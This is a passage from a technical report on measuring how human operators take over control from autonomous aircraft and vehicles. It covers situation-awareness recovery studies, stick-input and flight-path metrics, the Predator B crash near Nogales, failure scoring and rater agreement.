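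Endsley suggests that 30 to 60 answers per query for each design are enough when every operator tries every design. To get 30 answers at every delay, the team would need 240 frozen takeovers for one display and 480 to compare two. These totals are a rough guide and may be higher than necessary, because her figure was for comparing designs rather than plotting curves.

Failed takeovers can also distort the later points. If a run ends when the aircraft enters the closed airspace, freezes at 15 and 30 seconds include only operators who kept it out, and they probably understood the situation better than the rest. The team can avoid this by letting the simulation continue after the aircraft enters.

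All this requires a simulator. For live flight, Endsley suggests it might be possible to question one pilot aloud while another flies, but only with extreme caution.

### How quickly drivers rebuild a scene

The clearest published curve of situation awareness against viewing time comes from a study of drivers. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports an experiment that varied the length of a video clip instead of the timing of a freeze. Thirty-four participants each watched 24 animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road from the driver's viewpoint, with four or six other cars around them. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and came in random order. After each clip, participants rebuilt the final scene by placing cars on a plan of the road and marking whether each was slower than, as fast as or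 faster than their own. Two groups saw the same final scenes after clips of different lengths, so the researchers could separate the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of the scene.

How long participants needed to watch depended on what they were judging. Their errors in the number of cars did not improve significantly with clips longer than 7 seconds, nor did their errors in position with clips longer than 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, and the longer clip produced the better speed score in 23 of the 24 matched comparisons. Lu explains that people have to find the cars before they can follow them for long enough to judge their speed.

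These times probably underestimate how long real drivers need. The participants, who came from an engineering university, had nothing else to do, knew that they would have to rebuild the scene and didn't have to drive. The task also tested mostly level 1 awareness. Relative speed helps a driver project what comes next, but nobody asked participants to predict anything or to explain why a car might need to hand over control. On the other hand, every clip began with a scene they had never seen, whereas someone supervising a vehicle usually knows something about the scene already.

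Participants were also poor judges of their own awareness, as Endsley would expect. Those who felt they had enough time did not score significantly better than the others.

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) added hazards in a later Delft experiment, reported in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*. They analysed the results of 32 participants who watched clips with and without a hazard. In the hazardous clips, which lasted up to nine seconds, the car ahead braked to a standstill, and cars in the next lanes sometimes blocked the way round it. Participants had five seconds to choose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and doing nothing, and then they rebuilt the scene.

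The hazard made almost no difference to how well participants rebuilt the scene, except after one-second clips, when they placed the cars less accurately. At the end of those clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. They seem to have been watching the car ahead. An operator who sees the aircraft drifting towards a boundary may likewise ignore the other displays at first, although one driving experiment with students is weak evidence for that.

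Choosing the right action was harder than rebuilding the scene. For clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly about 95% of the time without a hazard but only 75% to 80% with one. More viewing time did not help, perhaps because the position of the blocking cars became clear only near the end of the clip. Many of the wrong choices were reasonable, since participants braked when they could have swerved. Their rebuilding scores were only loosely related to their choices, which is one reason researchers dispute how well such scores predict performance.

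A third experiment in Lu's thesis tested a way of starting the recovery earlier. Forty-one drivers in a simulator received a takeover request 5 seconds before they would have hit pedestrians, either alone or after a prompt, 12 seconds before the crossing, to watch the road. Drivers who received the prompt looked at the road and then took over better. In the invented trial, a similar prompt 7 seconds before the request could leave operators only 2.7 seconds away from reaching 90% of baseline when the request came. This assumes that watching the display restores awareness as quickly as flying the aircraft does.

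### Supervising uncrewed vehicles

In *Situation Awareness Recovery*, Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues (2014) studied recovery in a task closer to the military one. They used interruptions to degrade the awareness of people supervising uncrewed vehicles on a screen. In the first experiment, participants watched short videos of someone else doing the job and then answered questions about the situation, some of them after an interruption. In the second, participants guided the vehicles to targets themselves, and some had to break off for a visual search task in another panel.

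After an interruption, participants looked at more objects, spent less time on each look and often went back to objects they had already looked at. They also took longer to resume the task. The proposed explanation is that memory of the task fades during the interruption, so operators scan more to make up for it, and familiar objects on the screen remind them of what they had planned to do.

This suggests that a supervisor starts a takeover with an outdated picture, unlike the viewers of the Delft clips, who started with none. An old picture should speed up recovery when little has changed. It may slow recovery when something important has changed, because an operator who remembers that the map was reliable has no reason to question it. The time to resume the task is not the recovery time shown by the curve above, since people can resume before they understand what has changed.

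### Why estimates run from 3 seconds to 40

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reviews the driving research and gives a range of about 3 to 20 seconds, with one study at about 40. Much of the spread arises because the studies measured different things. The 3-second figure comes from Eriksson and Stanton, who timed how quickly drivers on real roads took back control. Mok and colleagues took a similar measurement after drivers had been using a tablet. The 40-second figure comes from a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, and Lu describes it as the time before vehicle control fully stabilises.

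| Estimate | What it marks |
|---|---|
| About 3 seconds | Taking back control on a real road |
| 5 to 8 seconds | Taking back control after using a tablet |
| 7 to 12 seconds | Knowing how many cars are nearby and where they are |
| About 12 seconds | Feeling ready to take over |
| 20 seconds or more | Judging the relative speeds of those cars |
| About 40 seconds | Driving with stable control |

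Only the third and fifth rows come from testing what people knew about a scene. The first two are response times. The last concerns the quality of control, as do the 15 to 25 seconds that drivers in the Iowa simulator needed to return to normal driving. The fourth records when people felt safe to take over, and the evidence for it is thin. The Department for Transport presents it as a finding from simulated driving, but Lu explains that it came from a pilot study in which seven people watched clips and pressed the space bar when they felt safe.

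The department's own trial shows that people can take control without fully understanding the situation. In driving simulators at two universities, 97 participants did activities such as reading a magazine or playing Tetris on a phone until the car signalled them to take over. Phone users took over sooner, but this didn't make the transition safe, and they often carried on with the activity even as they started to drive. Some participants needed more than the 10 seconds that the international rules for automated lane keeping allow.

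However, the researchers didn't test what drivers knew. They inferred awareness from where drivers looked, how they drove and how they rated themselves. Drivers rarely checked their mirrors, for example. They may have been unaware of the traffic behind them, or they may have seen the roadworks ahead and known that they only had to slow down. The researchers could have distinguished between the two by freezing the trial and asking drivers why the car had handed over control.

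Even studies that do test knowledge will produce different results if their scenes differ. Lu found large differences between scenes with the same viewing time and concluded that no single lead time suits every takeover. A military team's results will likewise depend on which queries it chooses. In the invented trial, awareness recovers to 90% of baseline in 9.7 seconds when the team pools all the queries. If scores on the query about which reading to trust started at the same level and returned to the same baseline, but with a time constant of 15 seconds instead of 6, they would reach 90% only after 24 seconds, 14 seconds after the time budget had run out.

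## Scoring by the control inputs that follow

Test pilots and flight-control engineers judge a takeover by how the operator flies afterwards. An operator can respond within 3 seconds, answer every query correctly and still overcorrect until the aircraft crosses the boundary. Evaluators can score control inputs in live flight without pausing the run, as they can with response time.

Even the direction of the first input adds information that response time misses. *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* (van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues, 2020) shows this in an experiment with eighteen airline pilots, who sat in a moving simulator on autopilot and did a task on a tablet. The experimenters blacked out the view and the instruments for half a minute, and then an alert announced that the autopilot was off. In some runs the simulator rolled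 to one side just before the artificial horizon reappeared and showed a bank to the other side. The pilots had to level the wings at once. They first rolled the wrong way in 14 of 72 such runs (19.4%), compared with 5 of 72 (6.9%) when the simulator had stayed still. Their correct responses took almost the same time in both cases, 1.93 and 1.95 seconds.

Ground-station operators feel no motion, but they can still expect the wrong bank. Van den Hoed and colleagues cite earlier experiments with non-pilots, some in a simulator that didn't move, in which a false expectation raised the error rate from 5–10% to 63–75%.

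### Measures of the vehicle

Vehicle measures start from the error, which is the difference between the vehicle's actual state and its target state. The error can be in heading, altitude, bank angle or distance from the planned track.

| Measure | Formula | What a bad value looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Peak deviation | $\max_i \lvert e_i\rvert$ | The aircraft comes close to a limit or breaks it |
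| Root-mean-square (RMS) error | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i^2}$ | The error stays large for much of the run, even if the peak is modest |
| Time to settle | Earliest $t$ after which $\lvert e\rvert \le L$ until the end | The aircraft takes long to settle, or never does |
| Overshoot | $\max\left(0,\ \max_i(-s\,e_i)\right)$ | The aircraft swings far past the target |

Here eᵢ is the error at sample i, N is the number of samples and L is the limit within which the error counts as settled. The sign s is +1 if the error started positive and −1 if it started negative, so overshoot counts only errors on the far side of the target.

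Driving researchers use similar measures. Gomaa and colleagues list the minimum time to collision, the maximum acceleration after the request, and the match between the car's path and an ideal one.

### Measures of the input

An aircraft can follow a good flight path even when the pilot is working very hard to keep it there. Lionel Alford, a US Air Force officer, argues in *How Compensation in Test and Evaluation Affects Aircraft Acquisition* that test pilots are too good at compensating for bad designs. In simulator studies at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, test pilots met the performance standards in most cases, even with flight controls that the designers had deliberately degraded to provoke oscillations. The article is an opinion piece, but the worry applies to takeovers too. A fresh operator may manage a poor transfer of control that a tired one could not, and the vehicle measures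 would look fine until a tired operator had to take over.

Testers can look for this extra work in the movements of the stick.

| Measure | Formula | What a bad value looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Number of times the stick changes direction by more than a set amount | The operator keeps undoing the last correction |
| Peak rate | $\max_i \lvert v_i\rvert$ | The operator jabs at the stick |
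| Aggressiveness | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i^2}$ | The stick moves much faster than in ordinary flying |
| Duty cycle | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i$ | The operator never waits for the aircraft to respond, or does nothing while the error grows |
| High-frequency share | $\int_{f_0}^{f_1} G\,df \Big/ \int_0^{f_1} G\,df$ | Much of the movement is faster than the task requires |

Here vᵢ is the speed of the stick in full deflections per second, and mᵢ is 1 when the stick is moving faster than a noise threshold and 0 otherwise, so duty cycle is the share of time the operator spends moving the stick. G is the power spectral density of the stick's position, which describes how much of the movement happens at each frequency f. The highest frequency the task requires is f₀, and the top of the range analysed is f₁, for example 2 hertz.

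The formulas above follow Niewind (2012), *Pilot Gain and the Workload Buildup Flight Test Technique*, a report from the German Aerospace Center. Niewind also sets mᵢ to 1 when the stick is against its stop, assuming that the pilot would push it further if possible. The US Air Force Test Pilot School plots aggressiveness against duty cycle so that pilots can read the result without a specialist's help. Fast but rare movements suggest that the pilot makes an input and waits for the aircraft to settle, while slow, constant movements suggest gentle but continuous control.

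High values of RMS stick speed and high-frequency power are not bad in themselves. According to Test Pilot School results that Niewind cites, both tend to rise when pilots have to work for better performance. In other tests, pilots deliberately flew gently or aggressively so that researchers could see which of 30 candidate measures changed accordingly, and these two were among those that did. They are therefore decent measures of how hard someone is flying, but a team still has to decide how hard the pilot should have been flying during the takeover.

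### Two pilots with the same peak

Suppose two pilots, Reyes and Novak, each take over an aircraft that is rolling to the right, and have to level its wings. These are the bank angles in degrees, with right as positive:

| Seconds after the switch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes | 12 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
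| Novak | 12 | 20 | 0 | −18 | −4 | 15 | 4 | −12 | −3 | 9 | 6 |

Reyes moves the stick left by 30% of full deflection in one second, holds it there for three, and returns it to the centre over the next two. Novak moves the stick for 15 of the 20 seconds, at 40% of full deflection per second, and changes direction five times.

| Measure | Reyes | Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Peak deviation | 20° | 20° |
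| RMS error | 8.7° | 11.3° |
| Time to settle within 5° | 8 seconds | More than 20 seconds |
| Overshoot | 0° | 18° |
| Reversals | 1 | 5 |
| Duty cycle | 15% | 75% |
| Aggressiveness (full deflections per second) | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Peak deviation can't separate the two, and RMS error separates them only weakly. An ordinary average of the bank angle would be worse still, because Novak's left and right banks cancel out. It would be 2.6 degrees for Novak and 5.5 for Reyes, so the pilot who nearly lost control would get the better score. The time to settle, the overshoot and the stick measures all make the difference obvious. (Reyes has one reversal because even a perfect correction ends with the stick coming back.)

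High-frequency share might miss Novak's problem, because dangerous oscillations can be slow and large. His aircraft swings back and forth only about once every eight seconds (0.125 hertz), well below the 0.7 hertz that Niewind's tracking task required of pilots.

Lampton and Klyde (2012), in *Power Frequency*, deal with this by combining frequency with size. They start from the cutoff frequency, below which half of the power in the stick movement lies, and multiply it by the peak power:

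$$\omega_G=\frac{\omega_{\text{cutoff}}\times\max G}{1000}$$

This measure was tested on flights by two test pilots in a Learjet whose computers can imitate other aircraft. The pilots approached about 300 feet to the side of the runway centreline, moved across to it at a height of 150 to 200 feet and landed. In some runs the software limited how fast the ailerons could move, which made the aircraft lag behind the stick. Both pilots then got into oscillations, and the safety pilot had to take control. The maximum power frequency of the stick input rose from 0.30 in the normal aircraft to 1.44 with the limit for one pilot, and from 0.37 to 0.69 for the other. The first pilot's maximum cutoff frequency fell from 4.11 to 3.63 radians per second. The divisor of 1,000 is arbitrary, so a threshold from the Learjet would not be meaningful for another aircraft.

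### Which seconds to score

The scores above cover the first 20 seconds after the switch of authority, and a different window would change them. If both pilots flew level from then on and the team scored a full minute, RMS error would drop to 5.2 degrees for Reyes and 6.7 for Novak, and much of the gap between them would disappear. The window should also have the same length for every pilot. If scoring stopped when the aircraft settled, Reyes would have a window of only eight seconds, containing little except the initial error, and an RMS error of 12.8 degrees. Novak's, over 20 seconds, would still be 11.3, so the ranking would reverse. Scoring in short slices, like the five-second ones in the Iowa driving study, also lets the team see when the trouble happened.

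The window should start at the switch, and the team also has to record the deviation the operator inherited. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, put 29 pilots of light aircraft in a simulator for the US Federal Aviation Administration and gave each four autopilot failures, 13 to 15 minutes apart. In one, the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 6 degrees per second. Half the pilots disconnected it within 8 seconds, but the times ranged from 1.8 to 107.1 seconds. If nothing opposed the roll, the bank would reach 12 degrees after 2 seconds and 48 degrees after 8. A slow pilot's peak deviation would therefore mostly reflect the delay, which response time already measures. The team should report the bank at the switch and the increase after it separately. Reyes and Novak both inherited 12 degrees of bank and let it grow by another 8.

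### Comparing operators with themselves

Some pilots move the stick far more than others. Niewind writes that nearly every flight-test organisation has a famous "high gain" pilot, who flies aggressively, and a "low gain" one, and that neither style is generally better. In the Learjet tests, two pilots flew the same task in the same normal aircraft, and the average cutoff frequency of the stick input was 1.47 radians per second for one and 2.90 for the other. A value of 2.90 after a takeover would be typical for the second pilot but nearly double the first pilot's average.

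Every operator therefore needs a baseline from flying the same manoeuvre manually, in the same wind and from the same bank and speed, but with the operator in control throughout. Compared with straight and level flight, almost any takeover would look frantic. If Novak's duty cycle is 70% when he levels the wings in ordinary manual flight, the 75% after the takeover is due more to Novak or the aircraft than to the handoff. If it's 20%, the handoff probably caused the increase. Operators also improve with practice, so the team should collect baseline runs both before and after the takeovers.

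### When a large input is right

A smoothness score penalises an operator who pushes the stick to its stop, even when nothing less would save the aircraft. In the invented trial, the aircraft drifts towards the closed airspace at some speed v. With t seconds left, it is a distance vt from the line. The smallest constant sideways acceleration that stops the drift in time is

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2vt}=\frac{v}{2t}$$

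An operator who starts to turn 4.8 seconds into the 10-second budget has 5.2 seconds left. One who starts at 8 seconds has 2 seconds left and must accelerate 2.6 times as hard. The second operator's input is larger because they started late, so it would be a mistake to also score it as bad flying.

The team can divide the acceleration the operator achieved by the acceleration the situation required. A result below 1 means the correction was too weak, and a result far above 1 suggests an overreaction. Liang and colleagues note that tight time budgets can produce fast takeovers but poor control, because drivers overreact. The team can then use reversals and settling time to score the flying after that first correction, when the emergency no longer justifies rough handling.

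### Controls that don't match

When a person takes over, the physical controls may be in a different position from the one the autonomy has been commanding. Suppose the autonomy is flying at 70% power while the throttle lever at the ground station sits at idle. If the system follows the lever as soon as the person takes over, the engine drops to idle although the operator has touched nothing. The mismatch for each control is the difference between its physical position and the position that would match the autonomy's last command. A mismatch is bad if it would push the vehicle outside its limits before the operator could react.

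The crash of a Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 had this kind of cause. US Customs and Border Protection flew the uncrewed aircraft from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US accident investigation board, explains that the same lever did different things on the two consoles. On the console in control of the aircraft, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle.

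The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the camera console. He didn't use the checklist, which required him to move that console's lever forward first, and the engine lost its fuel when control switched. He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The display in front of him showed no engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault. He then cut the data link so that the aircraft would fly a pre-programmed route. Without an engine, it kept descending and hit the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

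This was a transfer between consoles rather than from autonomy to a person, but the same mismatch can occur in both. A score based on how quickly he switched consoles or how smoothly he moved the stick would have missed the problem. The system had recorded the lever's position at the switch, which let investigators confirm the pilot's account. The NTSB also found that a similar aircraft operated by the Coast Guard had lost engine power after a change of operating positions in 2004, though that crew restarted the engine.

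The lever log doesn't show why the pilot made the mistake. He had 27 hours on the type and had not completed its training on handover procedures, according to the accident brief in *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues argue that many underlying errors not addressed in the NTSB's report contributed to the crash.

A design change proposed after the accident would have blocked the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match. Designers can also fit motors that keep the levers matched to the autonomy's commands. A trial of the design that blocks transfers should log each one it blocks.

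Mismatch can also build up in the trim, which sets the position the aircraft holds without any force on the stick. Beringer and Harris describe how an autopilot may trim against a pilot who tries to overpower it, until the forces become overwhelming. After one fatal approach to Chapel Hill, North Carolina, investigators found the trim fully nose-down, so the pilot had needed about 45 pounds of force just to fly level. Someone pulling that hard can hold the stick almost still, so a duty cycle calculated from stick position would be close to zero. Trials should log the trim and the force on the stick as well as its position.

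### Operators who command by waypoint

Many operators will never touch a stick. They click on a map or assign a task, and the autonomy does the flying. The aircraft's track then mostly measures the autonomy, so the team has to score the commands. Each of the main input errors has an equivalent:

- A **wrong command** would take the vehicle somewhere it shouldn't go, like a stick input in the wrong direction.
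- A **reversed command** is one that the operator cancels or contradicts within a set time, like a stick reversal.
- A **redundant command** repeats an order that is already in force, like needless stick movement.

An operator who sends the aircraft into the closed airspace, cancels that four seconds later and then clicks the correct waypoint three times has made one wrong command, one reversal and two redundant commands. The team can report each type as a share of all commands, along with how long each wrong command stayed in force. A reversal can be right if new information has arrived, so someone who doesn't know which design the operator was using should review the log and decide whether each reversal was a mistake.

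The logs also need to include the autonomy's replies. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 27 people, most of whom had never flown, work with an AI pilot on a simulated search for enemy ships. Each person tried four versions of the AI pilot at two levels of workload, and the software logged the number and location of their waypoint clicks. In one version, the aircraft headed for a new waypoint at once. In a second, a click was only a request, and when the AI couldn't comply, it displayed an alert and continued its own search pattern. In a third, the aircraft flew to the waypoint but steered around the range of the ships' weapons. Clicking the same spot again is redundant in the first version but may be a sensible response to a refusal in the second.

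### What pilot ratings add

Flight-test teams also ask the pilot to rate the aircraft's handling, usually on the Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in 1969. The pilot answers questions about whether the aircraft is controllable, whether adequate performance is possible with a tolerable workload, and whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 (the best) to 10 (the pilot lost control during some part of the task). The team must define "desired" and "adequate" performance beforehand. In the Learjet tests, for example, desired performance included touching down within 5 feet of the centreline, and adequate performance within 25 feet.

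Ratings can capture effort that the flight path doesn't show, and they agree fairly well with some of the stick measures. Across the 15 rated runs that Lampton and Klyde list, the correlation between the rating and the stick input works out to about 0.85 for maximum power frequency and about −0.14 for maximum cutoff frequency. Both figures are rough because only two pilots flew all the runs.

The pilots' comments can matter even more than their ratings. With the slowed ailerons, one pilot gave the Learjet a 10, while the other gave it a 6 and, in a later run, a 7. The second pilot said he had felt himself nearing a "cliff" and had backed off, which made his stick movements milder. Without that comment, an engineer might have concluded that the aircraft was safer than it was.

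The scale has several weaknesses for rating takeovers. It rates an aircraft in a particular task, so the team has to make the takeover itself the task, with its own standards, such as wings level within 8 seconds and no more than one overshoot. Pilots give a single number after the run, which doesn't show whether the first three seconds or the recovery went badly. The steps between ratings aren't equal, so a median is safer than a mean. The scale was also made for trained test pilots, and ordinary ground-station operators may not know what a better aircraft would feel like. A team could have test pilots rate the takeovers and ordinary operators fly them, but it would then have to check that the test pilots weren't compensating for problems that everyone else would be unable to handle.

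## Scoring by errors and failed transfers

Suppose an air force buys 50 of the aircraft from the invented trial, and each requests a takeover about 20 times a year. If 2% of takeovers fail, an aircraft will stray into closed airspace about 20 times a year across the fleet. A commander can decide whether that is acceptable, and an acquisition official can weigh it against the price of a better display. Knowing that operators now respond 0.6 seconds faster would help little with either decision.

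Operational testers therefore argue that the failure rate matters most. Quick responses, good awareness and smooth flying are valuable because they prevent failures, so a design that improved all three without preventing any failures would be little use in the field. Failure rates also let officials compare systems with very different time budgets. The US Navy's operational test force, OPTEVFOR, scores many tasks this way. Under its *Test Reporting Handbook* (2021), a scoring board marks results as hit or miss, pass or fail, or mission failure or not, and the resulting reports inform decisions about buying the system.

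### Defining failure before the trial

A handoff failure is a transfer that breaks a criterion fixed before the trial. In the invented trial, a takeover could fail in either of two ways:

- The operator makes no effective input within 10 seconds of the request.
- The aircraft enters the closed airspace within 60 seconds of the request.

The team needs both. An operator who starts to turn after 9.5 seconds meets the first time limit, but has to turn more than ten times as hard as one who starts after 4.8 seconds, and will almost certainly cross the line. An operator who does nothing might stay clear of the line because a gust pushes the aircraft away from it. The 60-second limit keeps the team from blaming the takeover for something that happens much later.

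The team also has to decide which runs to exclude. *Failure scoring Procedure*, an appendix to a US military specification, uses a series of yes-or-no questions to decide what counts as a failure. It excludes parts replaced on schedule before they break and malfunctions caused by not following the prescribed procedures. The second exclusion makes sense for hardware but would seriously distort handoff scores. The pilot of the Predator B that crashed near Nogales had skipped a checklist, so a scorer using this rule could have left the crash out.

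A better reason to exclude a run is that the test itself went wrong. OPTEVFOR's scoring board checks whether each run stayed within the planned conditions, whether the system was in the right configuration, and whether the operators were trained and representative. In a handoff trial, the people making these checks shouldn't know how the takeover ended, because they may be more likely to rule a run invalid if they know it failed.

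Some cases will still be disputed. The Navy's handbook discourages forced consensus. If the test team and the headquarters analysts can't agree, the chair ends the discussion and writes a summary of the disagreement that both sides accept. Two senior officials, one from each side of the organisation, then decide. The programme office, which is responsible for the system, may supply more information about a reported problem but can't edit the report.

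### Which errors to record

Engineers can't tell what to fix from a failure rate. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, call mission effectiveness the most popular measure for teams of people and automation, but argue that it often can't explain why a team performs badly. They recommend at least one measure from each of five classes: mission effectiveness, the automation's behaviour, the person's behaviour, the mental and physical states behind that behaviour, and collaboration. Their review of experiments from their own MIT laboratory found that they had often neglected measures of attention and collaboration while collecting several others that duplicated one another.

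Operational testers can meet part of this objection by recording the errors that occur in each transfer, whether or not it fails.

| Error | What reveals it | Can it recover without harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed request | The log shows a request but no takeover command, and the video shows no reaction | Yes, if the autonomy asks again in time or can hold a safe state |
| Late takeover | The first effective input comes after the time limit | Usually only if the limit is shorter than the time budget |
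| Assumed but unconfirmed transfer | The operator moves the stick or says "I have control" while the log still shows the autonomy in control | Yes, if the autonomy keeps flying until the operator tries again |
| Both sides or neither side in control | The authority logs of the aircraft and the ground station show an overlap or a gap | Usually in steady flight, but often not near the ground |
| Wrong mode | The mode in the log isn't the one the procedure requires | Yes, if the operator notices before the vehicle does something unwanted |
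| Wrong vehicle or target after takeover | The identity in the operator's command doesn't match the one in the request or test script | Yes after a wrong turn, no after a weapon hits |
| Premature release back to the autonomy | The operator gives back control while the fault persists or the vehicle is outside the autonomy's limits | Yes, if the autonomy refuses or makes a new request in time |
| Failure to notice that control has changed | The operator's actions, speech or answers don't fit who has control | Yes, until the vehicle needs something from the operator |

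In a wrong-mode error, an operator might take over the steering and not realise that the autonomy still controls the altitude. Software can find this error by comparing two columns of a log. Failure to notice a change of control is much harder to find, because an operator who leaves the stick alone may think the autonomy is flying, or may know they have control and see nothing to correct. The team has to ask the operator after the run or have people judge the video.

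One run can contain several errors. An operator who doesn't realise that the software rejected the takeover command may also take over late. The team should record both errors, but attribute the failure to the first error without which it would not have happened. Otherwise the counts for each cause will add up to more than the number of failures. The team should also mark errors that the operator or the system corrected in time. If the operator had noticed the rejection and repeated the command two seconds later, the takeover might have succeeded, but the problem with the display would remain and could cause a failure in a later run.

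Some of these errors will rarely occur unless the team provokes them. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends failure path testing, in which testers deliberately give a system invalid or unexpected inputs to see how it handles them. A handoff trial could test operators in a similar way by having the software occasionally reject a takeover command. The team would then see how long operators keep using the controls after the takeover has failed.

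### Failures per what?

Two versions of the same autonomy might produce these results in 50 missions of two hours each:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers attempted | 40 | 200 |
| Failed takeovers | 4 | 10 |
| Failures per takeover | 10% | 5% |
| Failures per flight hour | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Failures per mission | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Version 2 halves the risk that a takeover fails but requires five times as many takeovers, so it fails more than twice as often per mission. A display designer wants the failure rate per takeover, because the display can't change how often the autonomy requests one. A commander planning missions wants the rate per mission. For aircraft that stay up for days, the rate per hour is more useful. The number of takeovers has to include missed requests.

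A scripted trial can directly measure the failure rate per takeover, but not the rate per hour in service, because the test team decides how often takeovers happen. Suppose that 6 of the 288 takeovers in the invented trial fail, or 1 in 48, and that each of the 24 operators works for three hours. That is 72 hours in total, or one failure every 12 hours. If the aircraft requests a takeover only once every 50 hours in service, the same failure rate per takeover gives one failure every 2,400 hours, provided that operators handle rare requests as well as frequent ones.

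### Why false takeovers count too

In a false takeover, the operator takes control although the autonomy was working adequately, either in response to a needless request or on their own initiative. A team that counts only missed takeovers will favour designs that cause false ones, because the easiest way to miss fewer faults is to alert the operator at the slightest sign of one.

Suppose a trial has 40 faults and 200 quiet five-minute stretches. With a cautious alarm, operators miss 1 fault and take over needlessly in 90 quiet stretches. With a less sensitive alarm, they miss 4 faults and take over needlessly in 10. The cautious alarm prevents 3 missed takeovers but causes 80 more needless ones, each of which is another chance to make the errors listed above. If more than 3 of those 80 end in a failure, the cautious alarm does more harm than good.

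The balance is much worse in service, where faults are rarer. With one fault every 50 hours, there are 600 quiet stretches for each fault. If the rates from the trial still hold, the cautious alarm causes 240 extra false takeovers and prevents 0.075 missed takeovers per fault. It does net harm if at least 1 in 3,000 false takeovers fails.

In its manual for operational tests, the Department of Defense tells testers to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks as well as how often it performs its assigned tasks correctly. A needless takeover request seems to count as an unintended task. To check whether a takeover was needed, a team with a simulator can rerun the scenario from the same moment and leave the autonomy in control. In a live trial, the team has to rely on expert judgement.

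### Two raters and one video

When identifying an error requires judgement, two people should rate each video independently, after practising with written definitions on clips from outside the trial. They should not know which display the operator had or how the takeover ended, because a rater who knows that the takeover failed may interpret any hesitation as confusion.

Suppose two raters watch 100 clips and judge whether the operator noticed that control had changed.

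| | Second rater: did not notice | Second rater: noticed |
|---|---|---|
| **First rater: did not notice** | 10 | 6 |
| **First rater: noticed** | 4 | 80 |

The raters agree on 90 of the 100 clips, which sounds excellent. But most operators noticed, so the raters would often agree even if they assigned their ratings at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first rater flagged 16% of the clips and the second flagged 14%. By chance, both would flag a clip 0.16 × 0.14 = 2.2% of the time, and neither would flag it 0.84 × 0.86 = 72.2% of the time, so pₑ is about 0.745. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

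The raters agreed on only half of the 20 clips that either of them had flagged, even though a kappa of 0.61 counts as "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb. Kappa also tends to fall when errors are rare. If each rater flagged two clips out of 100 and only one was the same, they would agree on 98 clips, but kappa would be only 0.49. The team should publish the four counts along with kappa for each type of error. It should calculate kappa before the raters discuss the clips, then send the disputed ones to the scoring board. Even a perfect kappa doesn't prove that the raters are right, because both may miss an error that the camera can't show.

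### The US Army's robotic combat vehicles

The US Army has studied a form of teamwork in which transfers could fail in most of these ways. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a concept for the Army's next-generation combat vehicles in which seven soldiers ride in one crewed vehicle, accompanied by two uncrewed robotic vehicles. Two soldiers operate each of the three vehicles, and the seventh may command. For each robotic vehicle, one soldier handles the driving and the other the gun. A soldier could easily respond to a request from the wrong vehicle. Control of the driving could also change hands while control of the gun did not, so a trial would have to log the two separately.

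Huang and colleagues proposed measures of the crew's shared awareness, trust, workload and resilience, many of them based on who communicates with whom. They had no working robotic vehicles or experienced crews to study, so they relied on earlier literature and interviews with experts. Their measures still needed testing with real teams.

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers used real vehicles. The experiment followed a demonstration called Wingman, for which *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) reports feedback from soldiers and marines. At Fort Carson, eight soldiers formed four crews, each with an operator and a gunner for one robotic vehicle, and four more soldiers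 ran the crewed vehicles. They trained in simulation and then in the field before firing live ammunition.

Trained evaluators recorded video and audio of each run and scored it by the Army's gunnery standards, partly on how quickly the crew engaged its targets. Each crew had seven engagements and needed 70 points out of 100 to qualify in each. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. The five failures were in gunnery rather than in handoffs, and four of them belonged to the least experienced crew, which was slow to find and engage targets. The overall failure rate of 18% therefore describes none of the crews well.

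The soldiers also rated the trustworthiness of the robotic vehicles on a scale from 1 to 7. The vehicles' operators gave an average rating of 1.57, and the gunners gave 3.50. The soldiers did many tasks manually, even after substantial training. They had good reasons to be wary, since the systems were at an early stage and had technical problems, and safety rules limited the vehicles' speed in autonomous mode.

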